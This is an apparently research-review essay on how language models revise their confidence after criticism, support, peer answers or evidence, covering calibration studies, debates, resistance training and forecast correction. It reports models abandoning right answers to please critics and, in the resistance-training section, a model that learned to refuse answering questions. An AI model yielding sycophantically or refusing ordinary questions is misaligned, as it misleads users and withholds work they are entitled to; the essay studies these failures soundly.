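But the ratios may exaggerate the difference between criticism and support, because confidence can't go above 100%. If Gemma had overweighted support by the same factor of 2.58, its confidence in the example would have risen from 70% to 107%. The limit is tighter when both the model and the adviser are more reliable. If the model is 90% confident and the adviser is 90% accurate, agreement should raise confidence to 98.8%, so a jump to 100% would be only 1.14 times the ideal revision. After disagreement, a fall to zero would be 2.25 times the ideal revision.

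Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model would overweight agreement and disagreement alike, and that Gemma's near-ideal response to support therefore suggests sycophancy does not fully explain the result. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, and this limit could hide some overweighting of support. Comparing the revisions in log-odds, which have no upper limit, would be a fairer test.

### Too much weight on its own answer

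The other large error in Gemma's scores involved no criticism. When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice was blank, its confidence was 21 points too high. Seeing that answer gave it no new information, since it had just produced the answer itself from the same question.

Gemma wasn't simply copying what it saw. In another experiment, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its visible right answer with the wrong one. It changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it and 8.8% when they hadn't. When a version of the latitude test attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed that answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%), so the effect seems to depend on the answer being Gemma's own.

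*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six newer open-weight models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

In an ordinary chat, a model can see its first answer, so the two errors affect its confidence in opposite directions, and the net result depends on the model. After criticism, the smaller Gemma was 9 points overconfident, the larger Gemma was almost exactly right, and GPT-4o was 25 points underconfident. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed its visible answer 84% of the time, compared with 39% for each Gemma.

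The larger Gemma's near-perfect score is a little misleading because it resulted from two large errors cancelling out. They might not cancel if the model's first answer were further back in the conversation or the criticism were stronger.

The main pattern held in both of the other models when the first answer was hidden. Opposing advice moved confidence 3.40 times as far as it should have in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times in GPT-4o, while the ratios for supporting advice were 1.26 and 1.08. But GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points too low when the advice was blank, so about half of its 31-point shortfall after criticism may have come from repeating the question.

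Token probabilities weren't available for OpenAI's o1-preview, so the researchers could examine only its answers. The model changed 18% of its answers when they were visible to it and 43% when they were hidden. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after agreement (47%) than after disagreement (34%). It apparently couldn't use the advice, and the researchers didn't analyse this model further.

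### Bad news about a patient

Most of these models are now old, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested models with matched evidence that an intensive-care patient was getting worse or getting better, at three levels of strength. At every level, evidence of worsening moved the models' estimates further than evidence of improvement did.

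The researchers then divided each revision by the largest one possible in that direction, to account for the room left on the probability scale. An increase in risk from 20% to 40% is a quarter of the possible 80 percentage points, while a decrease from 20% to 10% is half of the possible 20. Unequal room helped explain the difference for weak evidence, but not for moderate or strong evidence. With strong evidence, worsening had the larger proportional effect in 67% of cases and improvement in 27%.

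This adjustment differs from comparing log-odds. Suppose the risk is 20% and the evidence either doubles or halves the odds. A Bayesian would move up to 33%, covering 17% of the distance to 100%, or down to 11%, covering 44% of the distance to 0%. At low risks, the adjustment therefore makes evidence of improvement look stronger than equally strong evidence of worsening. If most of the patients started with a risk below 50%, the models' bias towards worsening was larger than the adjusted figures suggest.

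A model can respond more strongly to evidence in one direction than in the other without deferring to a critic. For example, evidence that a patient is getting worse raises the model's estimate of risk but doesn't criticise the model. The difference in response isn't always large. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models with evidence from a prosecution or a defence and found that they came close to Bayes' rule by default. All of them deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

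### Confidence that rises during an argument

Models do not always lose confidence when their arguments are criticized. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. The average rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then to 83.3%, even though the models read their opponents' arguments between speeches.

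Only one side can win, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%. By the end, the average was 33 points too high. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. In any single debate, both might have had good reason for optimism, because each model stated its chance before reading its opponent's latest speech and so had different information. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling this mathematically impossible. But calibrated models couldn't be this optimistic on average, and their average confidence wouldn't rise predictably from one round to the next.

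When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also said that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. (The starting average looks perfect only because errors cancelled. Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 36% and GPT-4o mini at 57%.)

Two differences might reconcile this with Gemma's response to opposing advice. An opponent in a debate has to disagree, so its disagreement isn't evidence in the way that an adviser's is, and only the quality of its arguments should matter. The models could also see more of their own speeches as the debate went on, and Gemma became more confident when it could see its own answer. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test either explanation.

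They also measured confidence differently, by asking the model for a number. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the two measures aren't interchangeable, because token probabilities track the evidence for an answer, while a stated number depends more on how ready the model is to commit to it. A model's token probabilities might therefore fall after criticism while its stated confidence stayed high.

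### Estimates after a poor performance

A model's own poor performance also gives it a reason to lower its estimate. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to predict their scores on a task and then to estimate them again afterwards. In one task they identified 20 rough sketches, as in the game Pictionary. In another they answered 22 trivia questions, and in a third they answered 30 questions about a university whose data wasn't online. These are the average numbers of right answers:

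| Task | Participant | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
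| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, and its estimate rose by more than four. ChatGPT and Gemini never lowered their average estimates, although ChatGPT's hardly moved on the two sets of questions. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and got closer to the truth. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, therefore isn't quite right that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations.

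Nobody criticised the chatbots in this study. They got feedback on a few practice questions before making their predictions, but none on the main task, so they had to judge from their own answers how well they had done. The results therefore show that most were bad at noticing failure, but not that they would have ignored someone who pointed it out.

People lowered their estimates on all three tasks, but this did not always make them more accurate. On the trivia questions, their prediction had been almost right, and their later estimate of 9.7 was below the 11 they could expect from guessing. Claude Sonnet had underestimated its score on the same questions, so it was right to raise its estimate.

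Newer models don't all become more confident as they add to their own answers. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on an answer four times without challenging it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3 points, mostly on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. This evidence is weak because the study used only 15 questions per model. Its calibration errors are also hard to believe. Gemini's fell from 0.327 to almost zero when Harshavardhan repeated the questions in separate conversations, even though it couldn't have learned from the earlier ones.

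### Right and wrong criticism

Criticism can correct a model's mistake or cause one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared these two effects in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four small open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers without their reasons, and then answered again.

In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. There was also a mixed condition, in which three peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one. The table shows how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones:

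| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

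When peers were unanimously wrong, the share of right answers that models abandoned was 47 percentage points higher than when peers were mixed. The share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by only 19 points when peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The mixed condition skews this comparison because the right answer already had the most votes there, which gave the models some help towards it. Measuring from that baseline makes the effect of unanimous right peers smaller and the effect of unanimous wrong peers larger. Without subtracting the mixed condition, the difference between unanimous right and wrong peers is 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%) instead of 28. Qwen followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

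The scoring also makes it easier for a change to count as harm than as a correction. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a change to a wrong answer counts as a correction only if the model switches to the right option. If a model switched at random among four options, every right answer it changed would become wrong, but on average only a third of the wrong answers it changed would become right.

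Qu and colleagues suggest two further explanations. The questions that models got wrong were probably harder, and a bare answer may create doubt without helping a model solve the problem. One of their follow-up results gives a fairer comparison because it uses only questions that the models had got wrong at first. The models switched to their peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time when they all agreed on the right one. These similar rates look more like compliance than a particular tendency to follow bad advice.

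Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer made them change their answers less often, but not more selectively. The share of right answers they abandoned when their peers were wrong fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the share of wrong answers they corrected when their peers were right fell from 52.7% to 33.4%.

Some of the apparent conformity in such tests may have little to do with peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that much of it remains when the prompt doesn't attribute the competing answer to anyone. A model's initial confidence also poorly predicted whether it would abandon a right answer (median AUROC about 0.62).

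Qu and colleagues compared two cases with unanimous peers, one where the peers were wrong after the model answered correctly and one where they were right after it answered incorrectly. The peers disagreed with the model in both cases, so the comparison is between bad and good criticism and can't show whether criticism has more influence than support.

### If the adviser had only disagreed

Suppose Kumaran and colleagues had tested Gemma 3 12B only with opposing advice. With the first answer hidden, its confidence would have fallen, and fallen further when the adviser was more accurate. Without an ideal observer for comparison, this would have looked like a well-calibrated model taking criticism into account.

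A comparison with the ideal observer would have shown that the fall in Gemma's confidence was much too large. The obvious conclusion would have been that Gemma gives too much weight to advice in general. In that case, agreement should also have raised its confidence much too far, but with the first answer hidden, its confidence ended up only 5 points too high.

If the researchers had left the first answer visible, as it is in a normal chat, they would have found that Gemma was 9 points too confident after criticism. They might then have judged it slightly stubborn and tried to make it more responsive to criticism. But Gemma was already overreacting to criticism, and its excess confidence came from seeing its own answer.

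## What does correction in one direction do to errors in the other?

Suppose a model is 20 points overconfident on mathematics questions and 20 points underconfident on history questions. A user who has seen only its failures in mathematics tells it to be less confident. If the model takes 20 points off every estimate, its mathematics estimates become accurate, but its history estimates are now 40 points too low. With equal numbers of questions in the two subjects, the miscalibration term of the Brier score doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, while the AUROC stays the same.

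A good correction would have lowered only the mathematics estimates. Psychologists studied whether corrections are this selective in people long before anyone asked the same about language models.

### Making people less sure

In *Two Methods of Reducing Overconfidence*, Arkes, Christensen and colleagues (1987) gave people feedback on a few practice questions that were harder than they looked. This reduced their overconfidence on later questions. People may have concluded that the whole test was tricky, which is sensible if the practice questions are typical of it. But if the same practice questions came before an easy test, people who lowered their confidence by as much might become underconfident.

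Warnings against overconfidence can also reach people who have the opposite problem. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were off mainly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suspect that training analysts only against overconfidence just changes how readily they commit themselves, without making them think more carefully, and so replaces one bias with the opposite one. They offer this as a hypothesis for agencies to test.

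More direct evidence comes from *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games that teach people to spot misinformation. Earlier studies counted a game as successful if players gave fake news lower ratings after playing it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. They used the curves from which AUROC is calculated to measure people's ability to tell true news from fake separately from their general readiness to call news false. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games hadn't improved players' ability to tell them apart, but players had become more likely to call any item false, including the true ones.

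Some techniques are more selective. *Reducing Leader Overconfidence* (Roberto, 2018) cites an experiment with general knowledge questions on nine topics, such as state populations and calorie counts. People were overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. Some of them considered the alternative to their answer, which lowered their confidence equally on both kinds of topic. Others considered what they didn't know, which lowered their confidence only on the topics where they had been overconfident. Perhaps people can find an argument against almost any answer, but find many gaps in their knowledge only when there are many. If the researchers had used only the topics where people were overconfident, both techniques would have seemed to work.

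### Training models to stand firm

Language models often give up right answers when a user objects, so one remedy is to train them to resist. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared models trained only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do whichever was appropriate.

To make the training examples, the researchers had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the models generated several alternative replies, some when told to be accepting and others when told to be resistant, so each conversation branched. A reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. The researchers then paired alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with more points. The preferred reply kept a right answer in some pairs and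 gave up a wrong one in others, and balanced training used equal numbers of each kind.

The test was balanced too. In half of the conversations the model had started with the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one, and in the other half it was the other way round. These are the percentages of conversations that ended with the right answer:

| Model | Training | Partner was wrong | Partner was right | Overall |
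|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| | Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 |
| | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
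| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only to resist changing answers made the two smaller models 28 and 39 points better at keeping right answers, but 40 and 43 points worse at accepting them. The largest model became 48 points worse at accepting them and no better at keeping them, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions. No model trained this way reached 50% overall, which is what a model would score if it never changed its answer, with 100% for keeping right answers and 0% for accepting them.

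Training models only to accept persuasion was less damaging, but it didn't help much. It made the largest model 5 points better at accepting right answers and the two smaller models slightly worse.

Testing in only one direction would have hidden most of the harm from resistance training. Before either kind of training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims 60.8% of the time when an adversary argued for them. The rate fell to 22.7% after balanced training and to 15.1% after resistance training, so a developer who looked only at this test would choose the resistance-trained model, even though it could hardly be corrected.

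Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked each model whether it was sure of its answers. After this challenge, the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell 33 points from 73.1%. The resistance-trained model's accuracy fell only 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%. The model with balanced training scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

Balanced training seems to have worked so much better because it taught the model to compare its own answer with its partner's and pick the more plausible one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy when the balanced 8B model would change its answer. They could predict this almost as well from just two numbers, the probability the model gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to its partner's. However, the test conversations came from the same process as the training conversations, so they probably show balanced training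 at its best.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found balanced training less reliable. They distinguish two kinds of answer change. In unsupported yielding, the model has the right answer and abandons it because the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether it is sure. In rational updating, the model has a wrong answer and corrects it after seeing evidence, such as a passage from Wikipedia. They measured the two separately:

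yielding rate = share of right answers the model abandons under pressure

updating rate = share of wrong answers the model corrects after evidence

A good model should have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time on average and updated 60.7% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

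| Questions | Yielding, after resistance training | Updating, after resistance training | Yielding, after joint training | Updating, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

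On EX-FEVER, resistance training reduced updating far more than it reduced yielding. Updating fell by 53.7 points when the evidence was presented as a reference note and 48.9 points when the same text was presented as the user's claim.

Before training, the model answered 62.6% of these questions correctly. If users pressured it on every right answer and gave it evidence against every wrong one, resistance training would save right answers on about 21% of all questions (0.626 × 32.9) and lose corrections on about 20% (0.374 × 53.7), so the gains and losses would roughly cancel. This calculation is rough, partly because the training also lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers. The training would do more harm than good if users pressured the model less often or gave it evidence more often.

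On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced yielding and increased updating, so a loss of updating isn't inevitable. Across the four models, resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues counted a loss of updating in nine of those 12, though some of the losses were only a few points. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before training and became more likely to yield on all four sets.

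Training a model only to update could have the opposite side effect. On AQuA, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's updating rate by 15 points but also raised yielding by 11.7 points. Even joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues traced the two behaviours to many of the same components inside the model, which may be part of the reason.

In this study, evidence always supported the right answer and pressure always favoured a wrong one. A model could therefore do well by trusting anything that looked like a reference note. The results show that resistance training can make a model ignore good evidence, but they can't show whether joint training taught models to judge evidence better.

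### Rewarding accurate confidence

These studies trained models to keep or change their answers. Developers can also train a model's stated confidence directly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer.

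Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give its confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's stated confidence, then

reward = c − (p − c)²

If the answer's true chance of being right is q, this works out on average to

expected reward = q² − (p − q)²

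The second term penalises errors in both directions equally, as the Brier score does. The first term grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule would work here. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, and Damani and colleagues show that it can give a wrong answer a higher expected reward than the model's best answer. Suppose the best answer has a 30% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, giving that answer and stating 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.31, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% earns 0. With the Brier score, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.09 and the wrong one still earns 0, so the model does better by giving its best answer.

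The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, with some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions removed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets:

| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
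| | With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | No training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | With the Brier term | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA were both 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. A model with this error rate would get the same scores if it claimed 100% confidence every time.

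Lower confidence alone could account for most of the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 63% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. But lower confidence alone would have left the AUROC at 0.50. The rise to 0.69 shows that the model's confidence had also become a better guide to which of its answers were right.

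The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers already ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated confidence. But it was badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.36.

On the other question sets, training with the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also started out overconfident, so the experiment mainly shows that this reward can lower confidence selectively. The formula rewards an underconfident model just as much for raising its estimates, but Damani and colleagues didn't test one.

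### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

A cheaper kind of correction leaves the model alone and puts its estimates through a formula. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this with a system that searches the news and forecasts events. They thought that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and they suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. So they pushed every forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73:

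log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one. The method is a simple form of Platt scaling, with a coefficient taken from earlier research on combining forecasts. It moves forecasts away from 50% symmetrically, so 70% becomes 81.3% and 30% becomes 18.7%.

Moving a forecast from p to p′ improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to p′. This gives a break-even point halfway between them:

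| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | The correction helps if such events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% of the time |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% of the time |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% of the time |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% of the time |

A forecaster is underconfident if events forecast at 70% happen 74% of the time, but the correction still makes the score worse because it raises the forecast too far above 74%.

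On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correction improved the Brier score of forecasts averaged over ten separate attempts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When Alur and colleagues fitted the coefficient to other ForecastBench questions, the score was 0.1071, hardly any better. When they fitted it to a different collection of questions, the score was 0.1104, so the correction gave a little over half of the benefit.

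Their examples of hedging are less convincing than these scores. In one, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, after noting that it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but one rise doesn't show 60% was too low. In another, the model calculated a more than 99% chance that a swimming record would stand and then answered 97%, which does look like hedging.

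A year later, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to forecasts from GPT-5.1, again on ForecastBench. The Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They didn't test this difference for statistical significance, so it could be chance, but the correction didn't repeat its earlier success. The prompt included a warning that the scoring penalised overconfidence but no mention of underconfidence, so one might have expected GPT-5.1 to hedge.

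Averaging may explain part of the difference. The score of 0.1517 is for single forecasts, and the average of ten scored 0.1417. Suppose ten attempts at a question give forecasts between 60% and 95%. Some are too extreme by chance, and pushing them further makes them worse. The average has less of this noise, and it may be too cautious if each attempt found different evidence pointing the same way. The model and the questions also changed between the studies, so it's hard to tell how much averaging mattered.

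One set of forecasts can contain errors in both directions. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to many events, half from each of two sources. Events from the first source happen 65% of the time and events from the second 95% of the time, so the model is overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second. Overall, the events happen 80% of the time, so the model looks calibrated. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises every forecast to 91.7%. This almost fixes the underconfident forecasts but makes the overconfident ones much worse, and the average squared calibration error rises from 0.023 to 0.036. Correcting both would require multiplying the log-odds by about 0.45 for the first source and 2.1 for the second.

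Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports a real case. His system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistics. He therefore tried a formula with an adjustment for each source:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b + δ

Forecasts move away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. The number b moves every forecast towards "yes" or "no", and δ does the same for each source separately. Murphy estimated a, b and δ from forecasts whose outcomes he knew.

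Because all the sources share the same a, this formula still can't push the "yes" and "no" forecasts from one source further apart while bringing those from another closer together. In the system Murphy finally used, a simple statistical method made the DBnomics forecasts without the language model, so the contrast may reflect the system more than the model. He found no clear overall gain from calibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts, though smaller preliminary tests with another model had shown some improvement.

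The right correction can also change with the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. When asked for forecasts directly, the models were typically overconfident, especially when they gave high probabilities. When asked instead to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question, two versions of Claude Sonnet gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. The √3 correction wouldn't have helped, because the log-odds of 50% are zero and multiplying them by √3 leaves the forecast unchanged.

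Anyone who wants to correct forecasts therefore has to estimate the direction and size of the error from similar forecasts with known outcomes, made with the same model and prompt. It also helps to check the correction on forecasts that weren't used to choose it.

Multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by the same positive number keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, together with forecasts for related questions. The small model could raise one forecast of 70% and lower another, depending on the evidence for each. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

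### Marking down scientific claims

Some systems calibrate verbal labels instead of numbers. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tested a system that reads a small set of research papers, draws conclusions and labels how well the papers support each one. People had checked 96 such conclusions and rated the support moderate for 61 and weak for 35.

CalBrief's calibration step labels each conclusion by fixed rules. The label is "insufficient evidence" if no papers support the conclusion, and "uncertain" if the system finds specific gaps, such as a lack of outside validation. A conclusion is "moderate" only if at least two complementary kinds of paper support it and no serious gap remains. All other conclusions are "weak".

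The correction step downgraded 59 of the 61 conclusions that deserved a moderate rating, labelling 22 of them weak, 16 uncertain and 21 insufficient. It raised none of the 35 weak conclusions to moderate and lowered 33 of them to insufficient. Only 3% of its labels matched the human ratings, while labelling every conclusion moderate would have matched 64%.

Many of the downgrades came from confusing a narrow claim with a poorly supported one. If several papers show that a method works on a benchmark, a conclusion about that benchmark can be well supported. CalBrief marked such conclusions down because nobody had tested the method in real use, even when the conclusion didn't mention real use.

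The choice of labels also left much more room to underrate conclusions than to overrate them. The human ratings used only "moderate" and "weak". CalBrief added two labels for even less support but none for strong support, so it could underrate any conclusion but couldn't overrate a moderate one. To measure the effect, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the conclusions directly. With two labels, the models averaged 0.53 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the two human ratings equal weight. With all four labels, they averaged 0.22, and CalBrief scored 0.04. The extra labels therefore accounted for about 63% of the gap between the models' two-label score and CalBrief's score. Some of this drop may be unfair to the models, because the scoring counted "uncertain" as wrong even when the evidence was thin.

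CalBrief's labels were far too low, but they were still informative. The system labeled the evidence insufficient for 33 of the 35 weak conclusions but only 21 of the 61 moderate ones. If we read "insufficient evidence" as weak and every other label as moderate, 73 of the 96 labels (76%) match the human ratings. The best of the models that Fu and colleagues prompted directly in their main test matched 69%. This comparison favors CalBrief because we chose the cutoff after seeing the answers. But it suggests that the calibration step's main error was setting nearly every label too low, and that the labels still distinguished many of the stronger conclusions from the weaker ones.

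## How is a test built that can move an estimate either way?

CalBrief's labels left more room to underrate a conclusion than to overrate it, and a test of how a model revises its estimates can have the same fault. A symmetric design avoids this by giving the model equally good reasons to raise its estimates and to lower them.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model revises its estimated success rate on different kinds of coding task, such as parsing dates. For each kind, the researcher prepares an easy set and a hard set of tasks that fit the same short description. The model reads the description and estimates that it will solve 70% of the tasks, but it would solve 90% of the easy set and 50% of the hard one. A coin toss decides which set the model gets, and therefore whether its estimate is too low or too high. The researcher can then give it honest evidence in either direction.

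| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw items, from easy to hard, without looking at the model's estimates or results | Collecting failures, or testing only where the model is overconfident |
| 2. Record the first estimate before any feedback | Letting the feedback change the model's account of what it believed |
| 3. Assign evidence of overestimation, evidence of underestimation or a neutral challenge at random | Criticising only the estimates that deserve it |
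| 4. Match the wording and strength of the evidence in the two directions | Mistaking a response to phrasing or stronger evidence for a response to direction |
| 5. Take each second estimate in a fresh copy of the conversation | Letting one piece of feedback affect the response to the next |
| 6. Score the estimates against outcomes | Counting every revision as an improvement |

### Before the feedback

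The researcher can sort tasks into easy and hard by how often other models solve them. Sorting by the tested model's own failures would bias the result. For example, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark of 500 conversation scenarios in which a simulated user pressures a model. They wrote two candidates for each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This makes the benchmark better at finding failures, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also one of the eight models they tested, so its 42.3% failure rate is probably too high compared with the others'.

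The model has to give its first estimate before it gets feedback, because a complaint can change how it judges its earlier work. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models review finished reports and calculations that a user had criticised. In one version, the model first wrote down its main claims, with its evidence for and confidence in each. It was also told to use these notes to change only claims that it now considered unlikely. When the criticism was mistaken, models without notes spoiled 55% of the good drafts. Models that wrote the notes before reading the criticism spoiled 12%, and models that wrote them afterwards spoiled 45%.

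Recording an estimate can itself change how a model responds to feedback. A researcher should therefore record the estimate the same way for every item, whatever feedback follows, and shouldn't assume that the model would do as well in a conversation where nobody asked for one.

### Feedback in both directions

The researcher makes several copies of the conversation and adds a different message to each. One copy has the results of ten tasks drawn at random from the easy set, and another has the results of ten from the hard set. If the model solved nine of the easy tasks, an estimate with the Beta(7,3) distribution should rise from 0.70 to 0.80. If it solved five of the hard ones, the estimate should fall to 0.60. Another copy has a neutral request to reconsider.

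The test also needs invalid feedback. If a coin toss decides whether the user calls the estimate too high or too low, the user's claim is no reason to change the estimate.

In about 7% of random samples from the easy set, the model will have solved seven tasks or fewer, so the evidence won't support a higher estimate. The researcher should keep these samples, because replacing them with better ones would mean the sampling was no longer random.

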